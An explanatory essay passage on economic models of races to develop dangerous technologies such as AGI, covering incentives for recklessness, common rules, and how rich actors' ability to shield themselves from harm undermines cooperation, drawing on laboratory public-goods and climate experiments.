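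The promise is hard to make believable. Bova and colleagues let it take effect only if every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up profits while others keep theirs. But they acknowledge that a firm with enormous profits might gain enough power to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

### Why rivals end up equally reckless

During the Second World War, physicists in the American and German nuclear projects worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, was prepared to stop if the chance exceeded about three in a million. Calculations put it slightly lower, and the project went on. Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, since the main uncertainty was whether the physicists were using the right theory. A later hydrogen bomb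 test released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated, because they had misjudged one ingredient of the fuel.

In Polborn's model, each of N players develops its own version of a technology. Player i chooses x_i, which measures how loosely it restricts the technology. For a bomb, x could be the explosive yield, and for an AI system, how much it may do independently. A catastrophe occurs if any player's x reaches some unknown critical level. F(x) is the probability that this level is no higher than x, so the chance of a catastrophe is F(x_max), where x_max is the highest x anyone chooses.

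Looser restrictions also make a player stronger. If no catastrophe occurs, player i wins the prize with probability x_i^α / Σx_j^α, where the sum runs over all the players. The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is. A player whose x is 10% higher than its only rival's wins 57% of the time if α is 3 and 95% of the time if α is 30. The player's expected payoff is

U_i = [1 − F(x_max)] · (x_i^α / Σx_j^α) · π_i − F(x_max).

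Each player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, π_i for player i if they win, and 0 if they survive without winning. A player with π = 0.1 would accept a risk of catastrophe up to a tenth of the chance of winning. Compton's first reaction was that it would be better to live under the Nazis than to run any risk of ending humanity, which corresponds to π = 0. Polborn notes that most people, including Compton after some reflection, accept a small enough risk for a large enough gain.

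All the players end up at the same level of x, even if some value the prize much more than others. Suppose α is 1 and two rivals have chosen 100 and 80. The more careful one has a 44% chance of winning if both survive. Moving up to 100 would raise that to 50% without adding any danger, because its rival's choice of 100 already exposes everyone to that risk. Its caution therefore protects nobody and lowers its chance of winning the prize. In the weakest-link models of Hirshleifer and Varian, one careless actor could also make the others' care useless, but it did not take a prize from them as well.

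Once all the players are taking the same level of risk, nobody gains by becoming more careful alone, so the only temptation left is to take more risk than the rest. It is strongest for the player with the highest π, whom Polborn calls the most reckless. If that player prefers to stay at the common level, so does everyone else, but if it takes more risk, the others will follow. Replacing all the other players with more cautious ones would therefore change nothing, provided they still put some value on winning.

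The most reckless player weighs two effects of loosening its restrictions by 1%. Take two players with π = 0.1 and α = 3. The player's chance of winning, given survival, rises by α(N − 1)/N² = 0.75 percentage points, which is worth 0.00075 to it. The probability of survival falls by ε%, where ε is the *survival elasticity*: the percentage fall in the chance of survival for each 1% loosening. For example, if survival is 60% likely at x = 100 and 58.8% likely at x = 101, the chance has fallen by a fiftieth, and ε is 2. A catastrophe would cost the player 1 and also its expected share of the prize, π/N, a total of 1.05 here. Both effects are proportional to the current chance of survival, which cancels out. The player stays put only if 0.00075 is no more than 0.0105ε, so ε must be at least 0.071. For any N, π and α, the condition is

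(N − 1)/N² · π/(1 + π/N) · α ≤ ε,

where π is the most reckless player's value and ε is measured at the players' common level. Restraint can hold only where a little more looseness is sufficiently dangerous. As α grows, the left side eventually exceeds any possible ε, and everyone then abandons restraint, however small the prize.

With π = 0.1, the left side is about 0.024α for two players and 0.016α for five. A rivalry between two players is the worst case. If the chance of a catastrophe is proportional to x, the risk in the safest equilibrium when α is 3 is 6.7% with two players and 4.5% with five. When α is 30, the risk is 42% with two and 32% with five. These percentages stay the same if the technology is twice as dangerous at every level of x, because the players respond by halving x. If the technology were safer, they would likewise have an incentive to raise x until the risk was as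 high as before.

The prize does not justify any of this risk. If two players both stayed completely safe, each would have an even chance of winning the prize of 0.1, for an expected payoff of 0.05. In the race with α = 30, each has an expected payoff of −0.39. Maximum recklessness is also always an equilibrium, since no player can reduce the danger alone. Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium because players who moved in turn could avoid the others.

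Adding rivals has a different effect here than in the base model, where a fixed total harm was spread over more actors as their number grew. In Polborn's catastrophe each player loses everything regardless of how many others do, so more players do not reduce anyone's own loss. A small advantage is also less likely to beat four rivals than one. However, a player with many rivals expects a smaller share of the prize and so has less reason to avoid catastrophe. This effect is too weak to make more players worse than fewer as long as π is at most 1. At π = 4, which describes someone who would accept four chances of catastrophe for one chance of winning, three players would be worse than two.

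Polborn assumes that risk is the only downside of loosening restrictions. If becoming stronger also takes heavy investment, players who value the prize much less than the leaders may stay behind them, and even a very decisive contest need not lead to maximum recklessness.

### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of being first but leaves less for preventing a catastrophe. In the model, as more firms enter, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

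When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

This can be rational. Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 20 to a firm and that the firm would lose 20 in a catastrophe. If its only rival races alone, there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe, so the firm that stays out expects to lose 6. If it joins, the risk rises to 40%, but it has an even chance of winning the prize if there is no catastrophe. Its expected payoff is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so it expects to lose less by racing than by staying out. If neither firm raced, both would get 0, but a firm that raced alone would expect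 0.7 × 20 − 6 = 8, so an informal understanding not to race would be fragile.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of model, in which firms decide when to invest. It identifies a "suicide region", where competition pushes firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. The result challenges the logic of nuclear deterrence, which assumes that a large enough shared catastrophe will hold everyone back. Fear of the catastrophe restrains an actor only to the extent that its own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely.

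These models explain how AI executives could sincerely prefer a slower race while spending billions on the technology they warn about. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, says a firm may want regulation for selfish reasons, since a limit on everyone relieves it of the pressure to sacrifice safety. But the models cannot show whether any particular executive is sincere, because a firm that merely wanted to look responsible could say the same things.

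Whether extra resources make the race more dangerous depends on how many firms are in it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives, because firms can put more into safety as well as speed. Above that number, it makes a catastrophe more likely. Limiting access to computing power could therefore increase the risk of catastrophe from AGI in an industry with only a few firms. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

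### Do more rivals make a race more dangerous?

The two models give different results because adding a rival changes different things in each. In Polborn's 2025 model, safety uses no resources, and the danger depends only on the loosest version of the technology. A newcomer that matches the others adds no danger and makes a small advantage less likely to win the prize. In the 2026 model, firms divide one budget between safety and speed, and new entrants shift the industry's total resources towards speed.

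The danger of a race also depends on when actors are exposed to the risks they create. In Polborn's race, a player that loosens its restrictions endangers itself whether it wins or loses. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's shortcuts cause damage only if it wins, so a team with many rivals can cut corners knowing that its own negligence will probably do no harm. This alone makes a crowded race more dangerous, even though no team has a fixed budget.

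Polborn's assumptions suit cases such as the ignition of the atmosphere or the Brookhaven collider, in which one device would be about as dangerous as ten. The 2026 paper's assumptions suit an industry in which the same engineers and computers could work on either speed or safety. The two models lead to different conclusions about mergers. In Polborn's example with α = 30, reducing five competitors to two would raise the risk from 32% to 42%, and only a merger of the last two would end the contest. In the 2026 model, consolidation can improve matters well before only one firm is left.

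### How much time a common rule could gain

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between three AI laboratories. The race runs through a "takeoff period", from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If none occurs, they compete for a commercial prize, and a laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win it.

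Slowing down helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of this research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. But the laboratories also spend longer at each stage with models that are already dangerous. A laboratory that halves its research share lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22, because its computing power doubles every six months.

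Four of the figures behind the calculation come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: three companies, a takeoff period of 18 months at full speed, a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, and a 40% chance if the government capped the risk each company could take. Gan uses the 75% as an input to the scenario rather than estimating it, and treats it as the upper end of a range.

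Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, and then works out how strongly the prize must depend on speed for that to be an equilibrium. A one-year lead must multiply a laboratory's odds against each rival by 2.5. A laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals would then win 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

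A common rule in the model has all three laboratories devote the same share of their computing power to capability research, set at the level that is best for them jointly. They then have no reason to hurry for the prize, because one of the three wins it however fast they move together. The best share is 0.06%, close to a complete halt. With it, the takeoff period lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. If the rule may delay the finish by no more than a year, the best share is 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe is 47%. Gan considers only the laboratories' own interests in these calculations, leaving out losses to everyone else and what customers gain or lose from the delay.

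Racing laboratories move faster than an industry under a common rule because they need a larger reduction in danger to make another month of delay worthwhile. Gan measures danger as *cumulative hazard*, the sum of the monthly risks over the takeoff period. A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a chance of catastrophe of about 11%. Under a common rule, the month is worthwhile if it reduces cumulative hazard by 0.0025, because the industry loses only by waiting longer for its money. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. It counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which triples the requirement to 0.0075. The remaining 0.075 or so offsets its lower chance of winning the prize if it waits.

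### How much of the danger comes from the contest

The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher in the race than under the common rule, because the laboratories compete for the prize and because each ignores the external harm, the two-thirds of the hazard that falls on its rivals. If the prize no longer depended on speed but the laboratories still ignored the external harm, the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. Removing the contest first therefore closes 63 of the 69 points.

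If the laboratories instead took into account all the harm they cause one another but still competed for the prize, the chance would be 33%. Removing the contest after that would close the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard acts as if every benefit of speed were three times as large, including the benefit of taking the prize from a rival. With the contest alone, laboratories would put 3.1% of their computing power into research. If there were no contest but they ignored the external harm, they would put in 0.33%. With both forces, they would put in 50%. So neither 91% nor 39% is the contest's true share, and removing either force would reverse much of the increase in research.

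These results depend on how dangerous the technology is. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which matches the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The table compares the two cases. The 48-month figure is not in Gan's tables but follows from the paper's formula for how the research share affects timing.

| Result | 75% scenario | 25% scenario |
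|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in the race | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Best common research share | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Takeoff period under a common rule | 69 months | About 48 months |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by removing the contest second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

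At a full-speed risk of 25%, the common rule still makes a large difference, but the contest accounts for less than half of it on average. The case for a common rule is therefore more robust than any claim about which force matters more. Below a risk of about 12%, the method for measuring the contest fails, because speed is then so safe that laboratories would put more than half of their computing power into research even if it did nothing for their chance of the prize. Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan have medians of 5% to 10%, but these do not assume a full-speed takeoff, and an estimate that did should be higher.

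The contest's large role in the 75% scenario also results partly from the method. Gan assumes that laboratories use half of their computing power for capability research, finds that impatience and disregard for external harm explain only part of that share, and attributes the rest to the contest. If the laboratories raced for another reason, such as overconfidence about safety, Gan would be attributing its effect to the contest.

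Changing how much a lead matters has a large effect on the risk. If a lead mattered half as much, the laboratories would use 8% of their computing power for research, and the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would use the maximum of 95%, and the risk would rise to 81%. In Polborn's model, too, how decisive an advantage is can matter more than how highly the players value winning.

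Laboratories respond to better safety research by speeding up, which offsets part of its benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept to their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the lower danger would make delay less valuable, so they would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%. Requiring all three laboratories to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk to 54% while they race and to 4% under a common rule.

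Gan's results on the number of rivals are closer to those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues than to Polborn's. Two laboratories would spend 11% of their computing power on research and run a 53% risk. Three would spend 50% and run a 75% risk, and four or five would spend the maximum. Gan assumes here that the industry is equally dangerous at a given speed however many laboratories it contains, so each newcomer reduces the share of the hazard that any one laboratory is responsible for. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, more competition can lead individual laboratories to slow down. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five, because there are more laboratories that could cause a catastrophe.

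### When only one laboratory slows down

If one of the three laboratories cuts its research to 0.06%, the level that would be best for all of them, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction achieved when the same rule binds all three. Milder restraint achieves a similar share. If one laboratory cuts its research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, and this drop is 30% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

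Most of this benefit comes from the restrained laboratory's own caution. Each laboratory creates a third of the hazard in the model, so if one nearly stopped and the others carried on as before, the risk would fall to about 61%. The rivals' response lowers it by only about four more points. In Polborn's model, where the danger depends only on the loosest version, a single player's restraint would reduce the risk only if that player had been ahead of the others.

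When one firm slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer course, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, the response to a slight slowdown depends on how large the prize is compared with what each laboratory would be worth without it. With three laboratories, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that amount and speed up if it is less. With four, the prize must be more than eight times that amount for rivals to slow down. Gan's main scenario sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so rivals react only when the restrained laboratory falls far behind.

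## Actors who can shield themselves from the harm

In most of the race models, a catastrophe hits every player, whoever caused it. Many harms are easier to escape, at least for those who can pay. *Shielding* means paying to protect oneself from a harm that still falls on others. On a flood plain, a wealthy homeowner can build a wall around one house. A government that expects a dangerous virus to spread can buy the first doses of a vaccine for its own population. A company that sells a tool for finding software flaws can repair its own systems before releasing the tool, while hospitals and small firms that run the same software remain exposed.

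Most measures that protect one actor also affect others. Vaccinated people infect fewer of their neighbours, so a vaccine also gives others some protection. A flood wall can harm others by pushing water towards the house next door.

An actor who can shield itself from the harm can do well even if nobody holds back, unlike a free rider, who relies on other people's restraint. Shielding also differs from safe development, which prevents the harm for everyone. For example, a driver with faulty brakes can repair them, which protects pedestrians too, or make the car sturdier, which protects only the people inside.

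### Why a shield can turn a supporter of a ban into an opponent

In the ten-actor example, each actor gains 3 by developing a technology and loses 1 each time any actor, including itself, develops it. Suppose two of the ten are rich. A rich actor gains 6 from developing, and it can buy a shield for 4 that blocks all the harm to itself. The other eight cannot afford a shield.

| Outcome | Each rich actor | Each poor actor |
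|---|---|---|
| Nobody develops | 0 | 0 |
| All ten develop, without shields | 6 − 10 = −4 | 3 − 10 = −7 |
| All ten develop, and the rich buy shields | 6 − 4 = 2 | 3 − 10 = −7 |
| Only the two rich actors develop | 6 − 2 = 4 | −2 |

Without shields, all ten actors would be better off under a ban that bound everyone. Once the two rich actors have shields, they prefer that everybody develop the technology, because they get 2 that way and 0 under the ban. The eight poor actors still get −7 if everybody develops it, but two fewer actors now favor the ban. If the shields push the harm onto others, as a flood wall can, the poor lose more, because eight actors would share the harm that used to fall on ten, and each would end at 3 − 12.5 = −9.5.

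The last row of the table shows free riding. The rich actors do best when the other eight hold back, and they then have no use for a shield, since it would cost 4 to block a harm of 2. But they could use one if an agreement collapsed. An agreement sometimes holds because everyone expects it to collapse if anyone leaves. That prospect would keep an unshielded rich actor in, because a collapse would lower its payoff from 0 to −4. With a shield available, a collapse would raise its payoff from 0 to 2.

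An actor that buys a shield may still prefer a ban. If the shield cost 8, a rich actor would buy it once everyone was developing the technology, because it would end at −2 instead of −4, but it would rather have the ban. It opposes the ban only when the shield costs less than the benefit of 6. If poor actors could borrow enough to buy the shield at its original price of 4, they would end at −1 instead of −7, but they would also still want the ban. A company that spends heavily on its own defences may therefore be preparing for a race that it wants stopped.

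The shield's effectiveness also matters. At a price of 4, a rich actor facing ten developments should buy any shield that blocks more than 40% of the harm. But it prefers the race to the ban only if the shield blocks more than 80%, because otherwise the remaining harm would equal or exceed the 2 it hopes to gain.

In these examples, the rich would have developed the technology anyway, so the shield changes only their attitude to a ban. With a more harmful technology, the shield can also change whether they develop it. If each development harms every unshielded actor by 10 instead of 1, developing the technology without a shield is against the interests of all ten actors, because even a rich one would lose 10 to gain 6. A rich actor with a full shield pays 4 to gain 6, so it goes ahead. If both rich actors do so, each poor actor loses 20, whereas without shields nobody would have developed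 the technology.

In principle, the poor actors could pay the rich ones to agree to restraint. In the original example, if each of the eight poor actors paid 0.6, each rich actor would receive 2.4, which is more than the 2 it expects from the race, and the poor would end at −0.6 instead of −7. But each poor actor would be tempted to leave the payment to the other seven. The arrangement would also reward the rich for being able to cause harm without suffering it, which would give other actors a reason to acquire shields and demand payment too.

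### Experiments with private solutions

*Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) studies how people behave when some of them can solve a shared problem alone. It gives the example of a village threatened by a rising sea, where people can build a dam around the whole village or around a single house.

The experiment had 50 groups of four. In each round, members divided their points between a shared pool, a private pool and savings. If the shared pool reached 180 points, all four kept their savings. If it did not, only members who had put enough into their private pools kept theirs, and the rest earned nothing for that round. In half of the groups, every member had 90 points. In the other half, two members had 120 and two had 60. A private solution required 75, 65, 55 or 45 points in the private pool. This threshold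 changed every ten rounds, and in one set of rounds no private solution was available.

When there were no private solutions, groups succeeded 78% of the time, and unequal resources made no significant difference. Cooperation declined steadily as private solutions became cheaper. When a private solution cost 45 points, none of the groups with equal resources solved the problem together, and 93% of their members solved it alone. This did little damage, because an equal share of the shared solution would also have cost each member 45 points.

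The unequal groups did worse. At the same price, they reached the shared solution 26% of the time, and 55% of their members solved the problem alone. That left at least 19% of members, counted over all rounds, without either solution, compared with 7% in the equal groups. Members with 60 points put more of their resources into the shared pool than anyone else and also ran the highest risk of losing everything. The gap in earnings widened as private solutions became cheaper.

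A self-interested rich member will contribute no more to the shared solution than the private one costs. If everyone contributed in proportion to their resources, members with 120 points would give 60 each and members with 60 would give 30. When a private solution costs 55, a rich member saves 5 points by leaving. The two poor members have only 120 points together, so they cannot reach the 180 needed for the shared solution without help.

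Rich members also used this position to pressure the others. Gross and colleagues found that rich members tended to switch to private solutions when poor members contributed less. When a private solution was priced at 65 or 75, which only the rich could afford, the poor then contributed more. The payments from the poor to the rich in the ten-actor example would work in much the same way.

After each set of ten rounds, the members voted on whether to let an outsider decide for the whole group. The outsiders were 61 other participants, who generally favoured shared solutions and would have narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so handing over the decision was likely to cost the rich members money and help the poor ones. Among the poor, 51% voted to hand it over, compared with 37% of the rich, and groups did so only 30% of the time. The poor were more willing, as the ten-actor example predicts,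 but the difference was modest, and many members of both kinds voted against their likely interests.

Some people pay extra to avoid depending on others. *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons* (Gross and De Dreu, 2019) reports an earlier experiment in which four players each had 100 points to spend over ten rounds. A shared solution cost 160 points, or 40 each, and a private one cost between 40 and 80. When the private solution cost twice as much as an equal share of the shared one, 80% of players solved the problem together, but 15% still solved it alone. On average, groups switched to the shared solution only when the private one cost over 70% more than an equal share. How much a player spent on private protection was unrelated to their willingness to help strangers, which the researchers measured separately.

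So actors may have reasons other than selfishness for shielding themselves. Someone who distrusts the group, or who likes to be independent, may buy a shield even at a loss. Such an actor could still support a common rule if confident it would work.

Gross and De Dreu also let players punish one another, which took one point from the punisher and three from the target. Punishment made groups more likely to choose the shared solution but did not reduce free riding, although it has sustained cooperation in many other experiments. The players who gave most to the group mainly punished those who protected themselves, and those players punished them back. Overall, these groups ended up poorer than groups that could not punish.

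### Unequal wealth and unequal risk

Richer actors may differ from poorer ones in what they own, how much of the danger they face, or both. Experiments on climate change have varied these two factors separately, using a game in which each group must raise a target sum or risk losing its remaining money.

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) reports a version of the game in which 240 students played in groups of six. Each group had to put €120 into a common fund over ten rounds, and if it fell short, its members had a 50% chance of losing everything they had left. A computer made the contributions in the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, it took €12 each from three players and nothing from the other three, which left the poor players with €28 each and the rich players with €40.

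Five of ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of ten unequal ones, but with so few groups, that gap could easily be due to chance. When players could make two non-binding announcements of their intended contributions during the game, seven equal and six unequal groups succeeded. Much depended on the rich players, who gave an average of €3.17 in the first round where they had a choice in groups that went on to succeed, and €2.06 in groups that failed. After the game, 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should contribute more.

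The rich players in that experiment faced the same 50% risk as the poor and had more money to lose. Burton-Chellew, May and West (2013) tested what happens when the rich are also safer. In their unequal groups, two players had 80 units each and four had 20 each, and the group had to raise 120. When the rich faced a 65% or 50% chance of losing their money if the group failed, and the poor a 95% or 90% chance, only one of eight groups succeeded. When the rich faced the higher risk, six of eight did. Equal groups succeeded 87% of the time, and groups with unequal wealth but equal risk 62% of the time, according to Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019) in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*.

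The lower risk led the rich to give less, 36% of their money compared with 56% when everyone ran the same risk. To make up the difference, the poor would have had to give 78% of their money instead of 38%.

Yet every player could have gained from cooperation. If each rich player had given 35 units and each poor player 12.5, the group would have reached its target. Each rich player would have kept 45 units for certain. In a group that failed, a rich player could expect to keep at most 40, even by giving nothing. Each poor player would have kept 7.5 instead of an expected 2 at most. A partial shield can therefore prevent an agreement that would benefit even those who have it.

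Waichman and colleagues obtained very different results with 510 students. In their game, a group that missed the target had a two-thirds chance of a catastrophe. In equal groups, the catastrophe took 75% of each player's remaining money. In groups with unequal exposure, it took 90% from half of the players and 60% from the other half. In the last version, it took 60% from players who started with €48 and 90% from players who started with €32. The table shows how many groups reached the target in each experiment.

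| Experiment | Equal groups | Unequal wealth only | Unequal exposure only | Rich also less exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavoni and colleagues, without announcements | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tavoni and colleagues, with announcements | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Burton-Chellew, May and West | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | Not tested | 1 of 8 |
| Waichman and colleagues | 8 of 21 | 12 of 21 | 14 of 21 | 13 of 22 |

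In the experiment by Waichman and colleagues, groups with unequal exposure succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 38% for equal groups, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The equal groups also did worse than those in the other two experiments, which makes the unequal groups look better by comparison.

The result for richer, less exposed players is harder to dismiss. A player who cared only about expected earnings would have paid no more than €19.20 to prevent the catastrophe, whether rich or poor. Six such players would raise at most €115.20, which is €4.80 short of the target. If all players were purely self-interested, every group should therefore have failed, but 13 of 22 succeeded. In most of these successful groups, the rich paid in proportion to their wealth and did not contribute less because they were safer.

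Burton-Chellew, May and West may have found a different result because their groups depended more on individual rich players. Each rich player held a third of the group's money, compared with a fifth in the experiment by Waichman and colleagues, so the others would have found it harder to make up for a rich player who gave little.

### When the safer players still contribute

Other experiments have given players equal money but unequal risk. In *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues recruited 164 people online and put them in groups of four. Each player had £10, and the group had to raise £24. If it failed, two "resilient" players each had a 50% chance of losing their remaining money, and two "vulnerable" players each had a 90% chance.

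A resilient player who gave nothing could expect to keep at least £5, while one who paid an equal share of the target would keep £4. Yet only three of the 82 resilient players gave nothing. Resilient players gave £5.18 on average and vulnerable players gave £5.54, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Malthouse and colleagues suggest that the resilient players may have disliked the gamble or felt compassion for the others.

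How players became resilient mattered more. In some groups, the two best scorers in an arithmetic test became the resilient players, and in others the resilient players were chosen by lottery. Among the lottery groups, 76% met the target, compared with 40% of the test groups. Both resilient and vulnerable players gave more in the lottery groups, especially in the early rounds. Companies and governments usually get their protection by spending money and effort, which resembles the test more than the lottery. They may therefore feel less obliged to help those who remain exposed, though nobody in the experiment bought protection.

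The wider evidence on unequal risk is limited and mixed. Malthouse and colleagues found only two earlier experiments that varied vulnerability without also varying wealth. In a bargaining game by Mahajan, Kline and Tingley (2022), players with unequal vulnerability reached fewer agreements, but the safer players did not exploit the others. In a threshold game by Reindl (2022), unequal groups succeeded as often as equal ones, and the more vulnerable players gave more than the safer ones.

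Wealth can similarly affect who pays. European Scientist's *Do wealthy people contribute less to the fight against climate change* describes an experiment in which poorer players sometimes contributed up to twice as much as richer ones, and about 80% of the richest group behaved selfishly. A group can therefore meet its target while its poorest members bear most of the burden, and comparing only success rates would not reveal this.

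The experiments may disagree partly because some shields were more complete than others. In the experiment by Gross and colleagues, a private solution removed the whole danger, so a member who had bought one gained nothing more from the group. In the experiment by Malthouse and colleagues, resilient players still had a 50% chance of losing everything. Similarly, in the ten-actor example, a shield that blocks half of the harm is worth buying, but a rich actor who has one still favors the ban. This cannot be the full explanation, because cooperation collapsed in the experiment by Burton-Chellew, May and West even though the rich still faced a risk of at least 50%.

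A partial shield also protects less well when disasters recur. In *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018) simulated pairs of rich and poor players over four rounds. Contributions reduced the chance of later losses, and strategies spread through the simulated population when they earned more. When a disaster could strike in every round, the rich players contributed substantially even if each disaster would take a fifth of their wealth or less. Losing a fifth four times would leave them with 41% of their wealth. An actor that could withstand one accident might therefore support a common rule if it expected a series of them.

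### What the games can tell us about states and firms

A laboratory game lets researchers change one condition and keep the rest the same, which is impossible with historical cases. Gross and colleagues had the same groups play at every price, so they could show that cheaper private solutions reduced cooperation. Such games can also reveal behaviour that a calculation of self-interest would not predict, such as the generosity of the resilient players. They are much weaker evidence about how often international agreements will fail or how much protection from harm a company needs before it opposes regulation.

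In all these experiments, the danger came from outside, and the players could only choose whether to pay to prevent it. Malthouse and colleagues list this as a limitation of their game, since governments can also make others more vulnerable. A developer of a dangerous technology causes the danger and profits from it, and the profit gives a shielded developer another reason to go ahead. But people may blame a developer for causing harm more than they would blame a bystander for failing to prevent it, and fear of that blame might hold the developer back.

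The players were also individuals, mostly students or people recruited online in Western countries, and the sums were small. Participants in the experiment by Gross and colleagues earned €11.60 on average. Someone who gives up a few euros out of compassion may behave differently as a manager responsible for billions of other people's money. But states and firms can negotiate for years, inspect one another and link agreements, which these players could not do. Even two rounds of unenforceable announcements helped unequal groups in the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, so the results from games without communication may be too pessimistic.

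The games are also too optimistic because their players usually knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid the disaster. Tavoni and colleagues warn that real climate change is more uncertain and more gradual. Cooperation is much harder when players don't know this threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues tested that case, but all their players started with the same amount of money and could lose the same share of it. Few experiments have combined an unknown threshold with players who differ in how well they can shield themselves, although both conditions are likely with a new technology.

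Finally, exposure to harm varies within a state or firm. A government's leaders may have bunkers and medical care that its citizens lack, and an executive may have retired before the damage appears. The people making a decision respond to their own share of the harm, so if they are shielded and the public is not, they may see no reason to limit a technology that could badly hurt their country.

### Disasters that leave no shield

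If a technology could kill everyone, no actor could pay to escape, and the rich would have as much reason as the poor to want a ban. On this view, shielding matters only for smaller harms, and self-preservation should be enough to prevent the worst ones.

The ten-actor example supports part of this objection, because even a small chance of a disaster that no one can escape can cancel the effect of a shield. If each actor values its own survival at 1,000, and ten developments together carry a 0.2% chance of killing everyone, in addition to the harm that a shield can block, then each actor's expected loss from that risk is 2. This equals what a shielded rich actor would otherwise expect to gain from the race. If the risk were any higher, that actor would prefer the ban again.

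The rich actor may support a ban and still develop the technology without one. If the ten developments contribute equally to the risk, stopping alone would reduce the chance of extinction by only 0.02 percentage points. That reduction is worth 0.2 to the actor, which would give up a benefit of 6. It would stop alone only if its own development added at least 0.6 percentage points. If it supports a ban but its development adds less than that, it keeps developing the technology until there is a common rule, much like the firms that race at an expected loss.

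The rich actors would also choose a narrower rule than the poor would. If only one feature of the technology could cause extinction, and developers could leave it out without losing any benefit, a rule against that feature would let all ten go on developing the rest. The rich would then get 2 each, instead of the 0 they would get under a complete ban, while the poor would remain at −7. A powerful actor could therefore sincerely call for limits on extinction risks and still oppose limits on pollution, accidents or fraud, which it can protect itself against.

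A narrow rule against extinction risks would protect everyone from the worst outcome, but agreeing on it could make it harder to obtain a broader rule that also covers harms the rich can shield themselves from. If one agreement covers both, rich actors who fear extinction have a reason to accept limits on the other harms too. Once they have the narrow rule, they no longer have a reason to make concessions on those harms, and the poor lose their strongest argument.

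Actors can only partly shield themselves from many disasters. An epidemic or a nuclear war might kill most people but leave survivors in remote or well-stocked places. Whether an actor regards such a disaster as escapable depends on what it expects to lose even if it survives. A company that keeps its staff safe but loses its customers, suppliers and electricity is still badly harmed. Rich actors depend on many people who have no protection, so harm to those people can indirectly harm rich actors too.

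### Belief in a shield

Because actors decide based on what they expect, those who wrongly believe they can shield themselves from a harm may take the same risks as those who can. *Inequality is driving us over a cliff*, a chapter in a book on climate change and health, argues that a tiny elite is willing to risk the whole human enterprise. It attributes this recklessness mainly to a belief shared by "Davos people", named after the site of the World Economic Forum's annual meeting, that they can insulate themselves from what is coming. They could also have other reasons for behaving this way, such as doubting the danger itself.

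A rich actor that overestimates its shield also hurts itself. It opposes the ban because it expects a payoff of 2. If the shield blocks only half of the harm, its payoff is 6 − 4 − 5 = −3. If the shield fails completely, its payoff is −8, which is lower than the poor actors' payoff because it also spent 4 on the shield. Everyone would then have been better off under the ban.

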